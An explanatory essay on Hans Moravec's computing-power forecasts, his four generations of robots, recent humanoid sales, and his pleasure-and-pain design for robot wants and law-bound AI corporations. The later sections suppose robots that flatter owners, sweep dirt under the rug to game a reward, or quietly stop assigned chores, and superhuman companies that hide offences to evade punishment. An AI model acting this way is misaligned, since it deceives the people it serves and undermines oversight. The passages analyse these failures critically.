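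Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count. Evolution can produce one large neuron as easily as two small ones, he argued, so it should maximize computing per unit of tissue rather than per cell. He accepted that the retina is not typical of the brain but could not tell whether this made his estimate too high or too low. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, it might have evolved to be unusually tightly packed, or it might have been unable to use better designs that were open to the rest of the brain.

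Moravec had a better answer to people who thought that neurons do extra computing in their internal structure. His comparison starts with the output of the whole retina, so it already includes any computing inside the cells. This works better than counting neurons and guessing what each one does, though it doesn't help with parts of the brain whose output nobody can yet describe.

More recent estimates still vary widely. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four methods, one of which extends estimates for part of the brain, such as Moravec's, to the whole. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. That is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure and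 a hundred times his 1991 figure, although the units differ slightly and Carlsmith was judging what would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. The figures are close for a calculation that starts from a patch of tissue in the eye. At the growth rate of 1991, a hundredfold underestimate would delay the date when machines match the brain by 13 years.

### Were only the programs missing?

The date when hardware matches the brain is the date of human equivalence only if the programs are ready by then. John McCarthy, Moravec's old adviser, thought that only the programs were missing. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), written for Harvard University Press, he recommended publishing the manuscript but called its extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He accepted the projections but doubted that they mattered much. In *What is Artificial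 Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he still held that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a machine needs enormous computing to do what a person does easily, its designers have failed to understand how the task works. Bonnie Holte Bennett similarly objected in *AI Magazine* that hardware alone does not deliver performance.

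In 1992 Moravec tried to run his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from the machine, while his ordinary desktop computer gave him 20.

Moravec's main reply to McCarthy was that researchers had never really tested the importance of hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because laboratories used the gains to get cheaper machines, moving from one computer per institution to one per person. After 1990 the price stopped falling and the power rose, and computers soon began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. By his account, a 1-MIPS machine could follow a white line, a 10-MIPS machine could track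 a patch of grey, and a 100-MIPS machine could follow a road.

This explains the thirty poor years well, but leaves the theory with only about eight years of evidence. A further problem, which the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), is that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess precisely because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, and we can learn little about those problems from progress in vision.

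Hanson also asked whether Moravec would speed up AI by firing most researchers and spending their budgets on computers for the rest. Moravec worked through a toy model in which hardware is the limit because the researchers are assumed to keep up with it. A thousand researchers have one 100-MIPS workstation each, computer prices halve every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS, so they succeed in year 20. Firing half of them and giving the rest twice the computing power brings success only one year sooner. Keeping only ten researchers, with a supercomputer each, brings it forward to year 14, provided those ten can make all the discoveries of the original thousand. Moravec thought they could not, because progress takes a lot of trial and error, and some luck. He had conceded that with enough computing power, other bottlenecks would take over.

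Hardware also matters most during trial and error. While programming the Stanford Cart, Moravec often had to wait hours to learn whether a change had helped, and he had to leave many promising ideas untried because they would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred. Faster machines therefore help people find the right programs as well as run them. The game of Go is an example. In 2007 McCarthy blamed the poor play of Go programs on a missing "intellectual mechanism". In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo did have a new mechanism, neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves, but to find and train those networks DeepMind needed far more computing power than McCarthy had thought necessary.

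Both sides in this dispute assumed that some program would be enough to match the brain. Roger Penrose objected in The New York Review of Books that Moravec had hardly considered the possibility that no program would be.

### What the hardware brought

The cheap hardware arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That speed matches Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, at twice the price he had in mind and a few years before his deadline of 2030. It is ten times his estimate in *Mind Children*, at a fifth of the price he expected there for about 2028. Matching Carlsmith's figure would take about ten such cards, or $20,000. Supercomputers had reached ten trillion operations a second much earlier. In 2004 Virginia Tech exceeded that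 speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a ten-million-dollar machine of that power by 2010.

A graphics card, however, reaches its speed by doing thousands of simple sums at once, so it is not equally fast at everything, whereas Moravec's universal computer was supposed to be. When a commentator suggested in 1998 that specialised chips might bring human-level hardware sooner, Moravec agreed that they sometimes help but thought the advantage might be fleeting. It has lasted, because neural networks consist largely of simple sums that chips can do in parallel. The card also has too little memory. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes, about three thousand times as much as the card's 32,000 or so.

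Even so, the main shortage in the 2010s and early 2020s was knowledge of what to run. The discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, includes the claim that a thousand graphics processors were already about powerful enough to run a thousand brain-sized networks, and that only ignorance of the right algorithms stood in the way. McCarthy took the same position about machines many millions of times slower. His version now looks hard to defend. A language model with ten billion adjustable numbers needs roughly twenty billion operations to produce one word, so a 1-MIPS computer would take more than five hours per word, even if the model fitted in its memory. A far more efficient program may exist, but nobody has found one.

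The calculation almost entirely omits the computation needed for training. *Hans Moravec*, an entry in a wiki about the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, credits Moravec with getting the growth of processing power nearly right and discusses why human-level AI did not follow by 2010. (Moravec had predicted only that a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power by 2010, and he doubted that anyone would use one for AI.) One answer it reports is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a program running at about 10¹⁶ operations a second might take some 10³³ operations to train.

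Moravec partly anticipated this in his 1998 paper, which describes factories training robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copying the results into every robot. But a machine with a thousand times the power he estimated for the brain would need about 300 million years to perform Cotra's 10³³ operations. Even if her figure is a million times too high, the machine would need three centuries. Developers got around this by running very large numbers of chips together, which cost far more than the $1,000 on which Moravec based his date.

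The extra power also did not improve every ability in the order he expected. The 1998 paper compares computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did become good at chess and theorem proving early. But Moravec expected machines to talk intelligently on any subject only when the water covered the highest peaks, and by 2026 computers could hold such conversations while household robots still had difficulty with housework.

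## What were the four generations of robots, and what has been built?

Moravec expected the universal robot, his mass-produced machine for general physical work, to arrive in four generations of about ten years each. Each generation would match the brainpower of a more advanced animal than the last and add one major ability. He laid out the scheme most fully in *The Age of Robots* in 1993. By 1999 he had raised the computing power he assigned to each generation and chosen more specific animals for comparison.

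| Generation | Dates (1993) | Power (1993) | Power (1999) | Animal compared | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | 5,000 MIPS | Reptile, later lizard | Finding its way and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | Mammal, later mouse | Adjusting its behaviour by learning |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | 5 million MIPS | Primate, later monkey | Rehearsing tasks in a world model |
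| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasoning about the world model |

In the later version, the first three generations need three to five times as much computing power, and the fourth needs more than thirty times as much. Only the near-term dates moved later. In 1993 the first universal robots were expected in the decade beginning in 2000. In *Rise of the Robots* they appear "perhaps by 2010", but robots still reach human level by 2040.

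### One kitchen, four robots

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec explained the differences with a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef for Stroganoff.

Moravec's first-generation robot has the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". It can find its way around a house and handle the objects there. At 1,000 MIPS, its computer can only just maintain a coarse map while the robot drives. When the robot stops, the computer has time to map the worktop finely, locate the objects on it and plan the arm movements. But the cooking program is a fixed list of steps. If one of them makes the robot hit a cabinet, it will do so every time until the owner moves the work elsewhere or persuades the software company to change the program.

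The second-generation program offers alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and gives each a number that sets how likely the robot is to choose it. A collision triggers a "pain" signal, which lowers the numbers for whatever the robot has just done, while an efficient job triggers a "pleasure" signal, which raises them. After enough collisions with a cabinet, the robot chops with its other hand. But it has to physically make each mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is slow and can damage the cabinet.

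The third-generation robot can make its mistakes in its world model instead of the real world. Before cooking Stroganoff, it simulates the recipe many times. When the simulated elbow hits the simulated cabinet, the numbers change as they would after a real collision, and the robot will probably get the real dish right the first time. If the simulation runs slightly ahead of events, the robot can also foresee a mishap and stop. When idle, it can replay an earlier job and try variations. It can also watch someone else do a task and work out a program for doing the same.

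A world model takes far more knowledge than the earlier robots need, because the machine must recognise almost everything in a room before it can simulate it. Moravec proposed thousands of small learned models, some to recognise kinds of objects and others to predict how they behave, such as how much force it takes to turn a tap. By 1999 he wanted the simulation to cover people too, so that a robot could explain, if asked, that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners.

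Moravec did not extend the Stroganoff example to the fourth generation, but it is easy to do so. A reasoning program would query the world model, for instance to check whether the knife is on the countertop, and use the results to plan. The owner could just ask for dinner, and the robot would write its own cooking program.

In Moravec's example for this generation, someone mentions that the bath water is running, and the robot adds the flow to its model of the bathroom, which it can't see. The simulated bath overflows, so the robot goes to turn off the tap. A program that worked only with words would need a sentence stating that filling baths overflow, and countless others like it, while a simulator could predict such outcomes from a modest number of general principles. Moravec had a precedent for combining reasoning with simulation. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter wrote a geometry program that,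 before trying to prove two triangles congruent, made up an example with random numbers and measured it. If the triangles didn't match, the program dropped the attempt.

The same mishap becomes easier to correct with each generation. A first-generation robot has to be reprogrammed, a second-generation robot learns from a few collisions, and a third-generation robot needs only computing time to rehearse in simulation. The simulation has to be accurate, because a robot that rehearses with a cabinet in the wrong place will learn to hit the real one. Moravec knew that good simulators would be hard to build, and in 1999 he expected the job to occupy thousands of programmers, along with robots sent out to gather experience.

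### Hand-me-down supercomputers

In Moravec's scheme, each new ability would first run on supercomputers at the factory, under human supervision, and then move into the next generation of robots. For the first generation, supercomputers of about 100,000 MIPS would learn to recognise and grip particular objects, and the robots would carry the results. The second generation would do some learning on board. Factory machines of 3 million MIPS would test its pleasure and pain programs on simulated robots, because rough versions might damage real robots or endanger the testers.

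Third-generation robots would run simulations themselves, while supercomputers of 100 million MIPS did the harder reasoning. The supercomputers would take a complex goal, such as assembling a robot from a design, and work out a detailed program for reaching it. Moravec took this idea from Shakey, a mobile robot built in the late 1960s by SRI, a research institute in California. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described the robot's situation in sentences of logic, proved that some sequence of actions would lead to the result its users wanted, and took its plan from the proof. At 0.1 MIPS, Shakey could handle only a few blocks, but Moravec thought the idea was sound and needed a much more powerful computer.

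This arrangement is attractive because no generation depends on an untried invention. Engineers would have about ten years' experience with each ability, on expensive machines, before computers became cheap enough to put it in a robot.

Moravec's figures fit his scheme only roughly. He wrote that second-generation robots would have computers as powerful as the supercomputers behind the first generation, but their 30,000 MIPS is about a third of the supercomputers' 100,000. The third generation also has a third of the power of the supercomputers behind the second. The fourth has only about a thirtieth of the power of those behind the third, 3 million MIPS against 100 million, which is another sign that the 3 million was a slip.

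### The fossil record as a timetable

Justifying the scheme requires some reason to think that engineers could write programs to match a lizard in one decade and a mouse in the next. The hardware was easier to date. Moravec's comparison with the retina gave about 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, so he could convert the weight of an animal's brain to MIPS and estimate when a robot's computer would be that powerful.

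In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec argued that engineers could develop robots' programs by following the path of evolution, without any great theory of intelligence, because minds had evolved in small steps and every animal along the way was good enough to survive. Evolution had also produced trial changes at a fairly steady rate while brains grew exponentially, so he expected a steady engineering effort to keep pace with exponential growth in computer power.

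Moravec compared the growth of the largest nervous systems with that of large computers' memories. Wormlike animals with a few hundred neurons lived more than 570 million years ago, and the computers of about 1940 stored a few hundred bits. Amphibians with a few million neurons left the water 370 million years ago, and computers had millions of bits by 1965. Humans have about 100 billion neurons, and he expected 100 billion bits to be standard by about 2005. Computers would have taken 65 years to grow as much as nervous systems had in some 570 million, so he concluded that mind was evolving again at about ten million times the original speed. In *Robots*, a talk from October 2000, he gives doubling times of about fifteen million years for the largest nervous systems and a year or two for robot controllers, which yield a similar ratio.

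This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because more memory does not necessarily mean more skill. Moravec said that pairing one bit with one neuron was arbitrary and that only the growth rates mattered. Taken literally, the pairing would have put ordinary computers level with people in about 2005, though the same article compares the best robots of 2000 to guppies. Evolution's pace is also a poor guide to difficulty. In Moravec's account, the largest brains changed only slowly for about 150 million years, until the dinosaurs died out, and engineers have no equivalent reason to wait. But robots, unlike animals, cannot feed themselves, so each slightly cleverer robot needs a buyer.

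The animal comparisons also shifted as computers improved. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) compared a home computer of about 1,000 MIPS to a guppy, whose brain he said weighed a hundredth of a gram. The 2008 update of *Rise of the Robots* raised these figures to 10,000 MIPS and a tenth of a gram. Both articles gave a guppy's brainpower as what a utility robot needed to find its way reliably through unfamiliar places.

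Moravec's figure for the computing power of the first-generation, reptile-level robot rose from 1,000 MIPS in 1993 to 5,000 in 1999, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in 2008. He raised his human-level figure from 100 million MIPS to 300 million in 2003, then returned to 100 million in 2008. "Lizardlike" is therefore better read as a description of how a robot would behave than as a measure of its computing power.

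In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec pointed out a problem with giving every generation of robots ten years. Our ancestors took 300 million years to get from insectlike complexity to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach a mouse, 70 million more to reach a monkey and 50 million more to become human. He concluded that his time scale was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". Dividing the 42 years from 1998 to 2040 in those proportions would put lizard-level robots in about 2020, mouse-level in 2031, monkey-level in 2036 and human-level in 2040.

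His next forecasts came close to this. In a talk in October 2000, he predicted universal robots by 2020. In his 2003 article, he gave the same date and expected the mouselike generation within about thirty years. He also openly stated his assumption that evolutionary time "roughly estimates engineering difficulty". Animals had taken about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to the guppy, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would need 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution. Such a forecast can still be right after decades of disappointing robots, because it places most of the progress at the end, but it does require lizardlike robots by about 2020.

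### Vacuum cleaners and warehouse tugs

In 1998, Moravec thought his short-term forecasts in *Mind Children* had held up well. The one big exception was that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house.

Several small companies tried to sell cleaning, transport and security robots in the 1980s. These machines often cost more than $50,000 and followed prepared routes, which only experts could set up or change. No company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. Reliability was a problem as well as price. Customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. In Moravec's experience, buyers would forgive a failure only after about six months of good work. Rating robots by MIPS or by comparison with animals' brains doesn't measure this reliability, which decided whether they would sell.

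He set three new targets in 1998. Factory vehicles would work in unmapped areas by about 2000, small vacuum cleaners would reach homes by 2005, and universal robots would follow by 2010.

Robot vacuum cleaners arrived earlier than Moravec expected, but the first ones were simpler than the one he had described. *Universal Robots*, the fourth chapter of *Robot* (Moravec 1998), sketches a machine called Dustbot, with a dozen tiny cameras, a 1,000-MIPS computer and a three-dimensional map that gave it the spatial sense of a very small lizard. The Roomba, which iRobot put on sale in 2002 for about $200, had none of these. It moved at random, sensed only the obstacles right next to it and could get trapped in clutter. It owed more to the approach of Rodney Brooks, an iRobot founder who had given up on robots that model their surroundings, than to Moravec's. Vacuum cleaners that map a home went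 on sale in about 2010, the date Moravec gave in his 2000 talk.

The International Federation of Robotics counted close to 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most of them for chores such as floor cleaning and lawn mowing. Moravec had expected a mass market like this to pay for the next machines. He thought cleaning robots would gain arms for dusting and picking things up, larger robots would do several jobs, and eventually universal robots would do nearly all of them. The mass market now exists, but more than twenty years after the Roomba, nearly all household robots still do one job and have no arms.

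Moravec's own company, Seegrid, made robots for industry. Its first product was to be a cart that customers could train by pushing it through a building once, and in October 2003 he expected it to be on sale in about a year. Seegrid had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007, seven years after his original target for such vehicles. They were tugs that pulled loads around factories and warehouses, and each used about 5,000 MIPS to retrace a route a person had shown it. In 1999 Moravec had thought the same computing power would be enough for a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

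He was right about which jobs robots would do first. In the fifty years to 2003, industry had put about 100,000 self-guided vehicles to use. In 2025 alone, customers bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics, according to an IFR announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That was almost half of all professional service robots sold that year.

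No universal robot arrived by 2010. Moravec's 2008 update still gave that date, although in 2003 he had moved it to 2020. He had raised the computing power listed beside the 2010 date from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS, so he probably hadn't forgotten to revise the old text. By his own figures, a shortage of computing power can't explain the failure, because a few high-end desktop computers already ran at 50,000 MIPS in 2008.

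### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots began to sell in large numbers in 2025, mostly from Chinese companies. Estimates of the number vary widely. IFR counted about 7,000, but only included robots taller than 140 centimetres and meant for professional work outside research and entertainment. The research firm Omdia put the number at more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), and the market researcher IDC (2026) put it at more than 18,000. By Omdia's count, the Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while Figure AI and Tesla in the United States each shipped at most a few hundred.

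Sales then grew very fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its total for the first nine months was over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). A Chinese industry body claims a much higher figure for the first half, over 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

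By any of these counts, humanoids are a small part of robotics. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

How buyers use humanoids is more relevant to Moravec's forecast. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. Counterpoint found that entertainment and research (including producing training data) still made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance made up about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%.

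TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports another count, by a firm called SAG, in which industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same half-year. The two firms may classify similar robots differently, since a robot that greets shoppers could count as either commercial or guidance. But their counts differ too much for anyone to be confident about how many humanoids do productive work.

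Shipments are also weak evidence of ability, because they reflect what customers will pay for. The IFR judged that most uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. It said that to become practical everyday tools, humanoids still need robust manipulation, easier programming and standard safety rules, among other things. Moravec's first-generation robots would have done their programmed chores without a remote operator, so by the IFR's account the humanoids of 2025 were not yet universal robots.

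Robots look more promising in factories than in homes. Galbot, a Chinese maker, announced in March 2026 that it had successfully tested its technology on the production lines of the battery company CATL. Galbot's S1, a robot for heavy loads, has two arms and moves on wheels. Moravec expected in 1991 that the first universal robots would use wheels, because legs use too much power. But a robot on a production line deals with less variety than one in a home, because it handles much the same objects all day. UBTECH, another Chinese company, launched a brand of home robots for companionship, education and entertainment rather than housework. The first generation is therefore late even by the revised date of 2020.

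### Mathematics before housework

Robots' abilities have also arrived in a different order than Moravec predicted. Many current robots take instructions in ordinary language, which he did not expect until the fourth generation, but they cannot handle objects as dependably as he expected of the first.

Part of this would not have surprised Moravec. In 1993 he expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in forty years, and he thought the conventional AI industry would develop them separately from robots. In an interview with IT World Canada in the early 2000s, he said that it is "much, much harder" for a computer to vacuum the rug than to prove theorems. By late 2026, AI systems were doing research-level mathematics and solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while humanoids often still needed a person to guide them.

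Moravec did not expect common sense to develop without a body. In his scheme, a fourth-generation robot would understand a sentence about a bath because it could simulate the bath. Engineers would then put these simulators into ordinary computer programs, which would understand the physical world through robots' experience.

In practice, language models helped robots instead. They learned from text, and later from images, to answer everyday questions about baths and bicycles that were far beyond the programs of 1991. Engineers then adapted them to control robots, creating vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

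The bottom-up thesis has held up very well in its claim that perceiving and acting are harder than formal reasoning. Its other claim, that robotics would be the fastest route to general intelligence, has mostly failed, because the most capable systems of 2026 did not come out of robotics. The old top-down school was not right either, because language models learned common sense from examples rather than from sentences of logic like those of Cyc.

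Moravec also did not foresee that neural networks and massive parallelism would work. In 1991 he listed both among the fads that produce a simple demonstration and then bog down on real problems. He expected the first universal robots to run on "quite conventional computers".

He has a partial defence, which is that language models may have acquired the results of bottom-up learning second-hand. People with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, and put much of what they know about kitchens into it. This would help to explain why a model can describe how to chop beef when a robot running a similar model struggles to do it, since recipes rarely mention how tightly to grip the knife.

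Robot makers are now taking up the main idea of the third generation. Counterpoint, a market research firm, describes a growing practice of adding world models to vision-language-action models, so that the software predicts how a scene will change as well as choosing the next movement. Counterpoint says that vision-language-action models are weak at learning physical rules, and that adding world models makes robots steadier in changing surroundings and better at tasks for which they have few or no examples. It gives no test results. In a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour in 2022 by practising in a world model that it built from its own experience.

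Moravec's world model would have held a labelled object for everything in the room, so that a reasoning program could look up the knife. The new world models are usually neural networks that learn to predict what happens next, with no list of objects for a program to consult.

His plan for gathering the knowledge is closer to what has happened. In 1993 he thought that simulators would need data from working robots, collected in a large, systematic effort under human supervision. Producing such data is now one of the main uses of humanoids, and the manufacturer Leju Robotics has put its robots in several centres to do this. But most of the learning still takes place on large computers elsewhere, and the robot carries a finished copy of what was learned, as in Moravec's first generation.

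Moravec believed that enough computing power eventually brings human-level ability. In 2008 he said that an animal or human skill would count against this belief if robots still could not manage it once they had the computing power to match a whole brain. Housework is now a candidate. But affordable hardware has matched his estimate for the brain only since 2025, and only in raw arithmetic, so there has been little time to find the right programs. The obstacle may also be partly mechanical. Moravec thought in 2008 that bodies good enough for manual work already existed and that only the artificial brain was missing. If today's robot hands are too clumsy or too fragile for housework, he was wrong about the bodies, and the slow progress is weaker evidence against his belief about computing than it seems.

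## How were the robots' wants to be designed?

Moravec thought engineers could choose what robots would like and dislike. They would do this with a conditioning system, a set of programs that sends a robot "pleasure" and "pain" signals to make some actions more likely and others less likely. In *Mind Children* he applied it to individual robots, and by 1993 he was proposing much the same structure for superintelligent companies, with corporate law built into it.

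An earlier version involved no learning. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, imagined sending Uranus, a robot his laboratory was developing, to fetch a cup from behind the third door in a corridor. Because of garish posters and poor light, the robot misses the second door, loses count and heads through the fourth, which leads to a stairwell. While one program runs the errand, another estimates the likelihood of a drop nearby. As the estimate rises, a companion program gains priority until it takes over from the cup-fetching program, slows the robot and backs it away.

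Someone watching might say that the robot got scared and forgot its errand. Moravec thought this description was fair, because a hint of danger can divert an octopus from chasing a meal in the same way, and most people are willing to call that fear.

Uranus would have feared stairs only because a programmer had anticipated them, but a robot that learned by conditioning could acquire preferences that nobody had written down.

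### How a robot learns to use its other hand

The second-generation robot making Stroganoff chooses between its right and left hands using numbers that Moravec called weights. "Pain" lowers the weights of whatever the robot has just done, and "pleasure" raises them.

Moravec gave no numbers, so the ones in this example are illustrative. Both hands start with a weight of 1, and the robot picks each hand in proportion to its weight. The right elbow hits the cabinet every time the robot chops with its right hand, and each collision halves that hand's weight.

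| Collisions so far | Right hand's weight | Chance of using the right hand | Average number of jobs to the next collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20% | 5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 11% | 9 |

After three collisions the weights are 1/8 and 1, so the robot uses its right hand one time in nine. Reaching that point takes ten jobs on average. A robot learns from pain more slowly as it improves, because it makes fewer mistakes and so gets the corrective signal less often.

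Pleasure would speed this up. If every clean job also doubled the left hand's weight, each job would shift the odds by the same amount whichever hand the robot used, and the chance of it using the right hand would fall to 11% after only three jobs.

In this example the chance never reaches zero, which is useful in a kitchen. If the owner moves the cabinet, the robot will eventually try its right hand again and find that it works. The same feature would be alarming if the elbow were hitting a child. Such a system discourages actions without forbidding them, and discourages most of them only after they have gone wrong at least once.

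It also can't identify which recent choice caused the trouble. If the robot picked up the long knife just before the collision, the weight for choosing that knife drops too. Over many jobs this should mostly even out, since the knife will also be used when things go well. But a harmless choice that usually comes just before trouble will look as bad as the choice that causes it.

The basic idea was about forty years old. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "P-type machine", which starts with an incomplete program. Proudfoot (2017) explains that a "pain" stimulus cancels tentative lines of the program, while a "pleasure" stimulus makes them permanent. Turing thought that training a child depends largely on rewards and punishments, and that a similar method ought to work for a machine. Later experience can reverse Moravec's weights, unlike Turing's permanent lines. Moravec also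 wanted many of the signals to come from detectors inside the robot, so that it could keep learning without a teacher present.

### Building a character

Owners could still do some of the teaching. If the pleasure programs respond to the word "good" and the pain programs to the word "bad", a person can slowly train the robot to do new tasks, as one might train a small mammal. The remaining signals come from detectors the manufacturer has installed. Moravec argued that the combination of its detectors and its home would give each robot a distinct character. He told Platt that the signals would determine "what it likes to do and what it prefers not to do".

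Adding a detector therefore gives a robot a new trait. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Leithauser quotes, a large and dangerous robot has a detector that sends a pain signal when people are near. This makes the robot shy of people and so less likely to hurt them. Leithauser complained that Moravec soon dropped the quotation marks around "pain" and wrote as if robots and people felt the same thing. The design doesn't depend on whether the robot feels pain, since the signal makes it keep its distance either way.

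Boredom works the same way. A robot that finds a door shut and can't open it might say "knock knock" forever. Moravec compared it to a wasp that leaves a paralysed caterpillar outside her burrow while she opens the entrance. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a short distance, she drags it back and repeats the motions of opening the burrow, even though it is already open. She will apparently keep doing this until she or the experimenter is exhausted. Moravec's remedy was a module that detects repetition and sends a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot gradually gives up and turns to something else.

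Amol Mali, who wrote reading notes on the book in 1995, saw the flaw in this. Suppose the robot's job is to wake someone asleep behind the door. It should keep knocking until the sleeper gets up, like an alarm clock, but the boredom module will train it to stop. The designer wanted to discourage pointless repetition, but the module detects all repetition, whether or not it is pointless. Another module could be added to recognise useful repetition, but it would need its own definition of "useful" and would introduce its own mistakes.

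The shy robot has a similar problem. Keeping away from people makes it safer, but also less likely to pull someone out of a fire. Each trait is a sensible response to one situation, but the robot will carry it into others.

The most ambitious trait Moravec proposed for robots was love. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that a robot serving a person could estimate what makes its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make the owner happier. Another robot watching this would describe it as loving. The difficulty is how the robot estimates happiness. If it judges by smiles and compliments, it will learn to elicit them, and flattery may be an easier way to do that than good service.

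By the time he spoke to Platt, Moravec's idea of a robot's love for its owner had changed from wanting to please the owner to caring about the owner's interests. He described a fourth-generation robot that would care enough to point out when its owner's wishes were unwise. A robot that aims to please will bring its owner another drink, but one that cares about the owner's interests may refuse. Moravec didn't say how a programmer would specify either kind of love.

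### Why the wants needed testing

Each module is simple, but a robot would have many, and Moravec did not think anyone could predict how they would interact. He expected that a conditioning system might even "censor an entire application program" if the results were consistently bad. An owner might then find that the robot had stopped doing the laundry because of the combined effects of dozens of modules over months of experience.

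His plan to screen sets of modules on simulated robots first was a sensible precaution, and he acknowledged its limits. Testing a set in a real robot would still be "the acid test", and the simulator would have gaps and distortions without a large and systematic effort to collect data.

Moravec's factory simulator for second-generation robots would probably have been weakest at modeling people. It was a kind of common-sense physics, with learned models of things like whether a certain grip can lift a certain object. Models of human beliefs and feelings came only with the third generation. So the simulator could show that a set of modules led to broken plates, but it would have been much worse at showing that a robot had learned to bully its owner.

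Simulation also gave robots a new way to go wrong. In 1991 Moravec suggested that a robot could invent some of its own programs with help from a simpler training program. While the robot practised in simulation, the training program would measure how nearly a series of actions achieved the desired task and supply the "good" and "bad" signals. Researchers now call such a measure a reward function. It is attractive because judging whether a floor is clean is much easier than cleaning it. But the robot learns to do whatever scores highly, and if the measure counts only visible dirt, the robot can learn to sweep the dirt under the rug.

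A robot could score well on all the signals Moravec listed and still serve raw beef. In the version he published in 2000, a well-designed set of signals rewards the robot for doing a job fast and keeping its batteries charged, and penalises it for hitting or breaking things. *Rise of the Robots* gives almost the same list. These were only examples, and a manufacturer would surely add to them, but it is harder to write a detector for a good dinner than for a flat battery.

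### Companies that enjoy obeying the law

Moravec expected that companies would eventually run without human staff, controlled by minds far more capable than ours. He thought existing law offered a starting point for governing them. A corporation can already own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life. A court can fine, restrict or dissolve it even if there is nobody to imprison.

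Punishment alone may not restrain a company that is cleverer than the court, because a company that merely dislikes fines has a reason to hide its offences and look for loopholes. Moravec therefore wanted to build a desire to obey the law into the company's software. As in his robots, conditioning modules would determine which outcomes counted as good, or axioms would do so in a more logical system.

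Moravec's model was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, set out in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Moravec proposed an elaborate counterpart, perhaps the whole body of corporate law with provisions on human rights and monopoly added. He believed people could "buy enormous safety" by making this code compulsory.

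Asimov ranked his laws, whereas Moravec wanted "relative weightings" to resolve conflicts. Weights are probably unavoidable with so many laws, because no one could put all of corporate law in strict order. But with weights, a large enough gain under one law can outweigh a small breach of another, and someone has to decide how large that gain must be.

Asimov had already described a conflict between a robot's drives in "Runaround", where a robot on Mercury has an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation and a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. At a certain distance from the pool, the instinct and the order balance, and the robot runs in circles.

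Moravec added further safeguards to the core law:

- Police clauses would cause law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or, if necessary, by force. Voters might extend these clauses to defend Earth against threats from space.
- Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make an overgrown company split into competing parts, so that no single machine mind became too powerful.
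- Other clauses would restrict the powers that companies could sell to people, since a malicious customer with a superhuman robot could do far more damage than one without.

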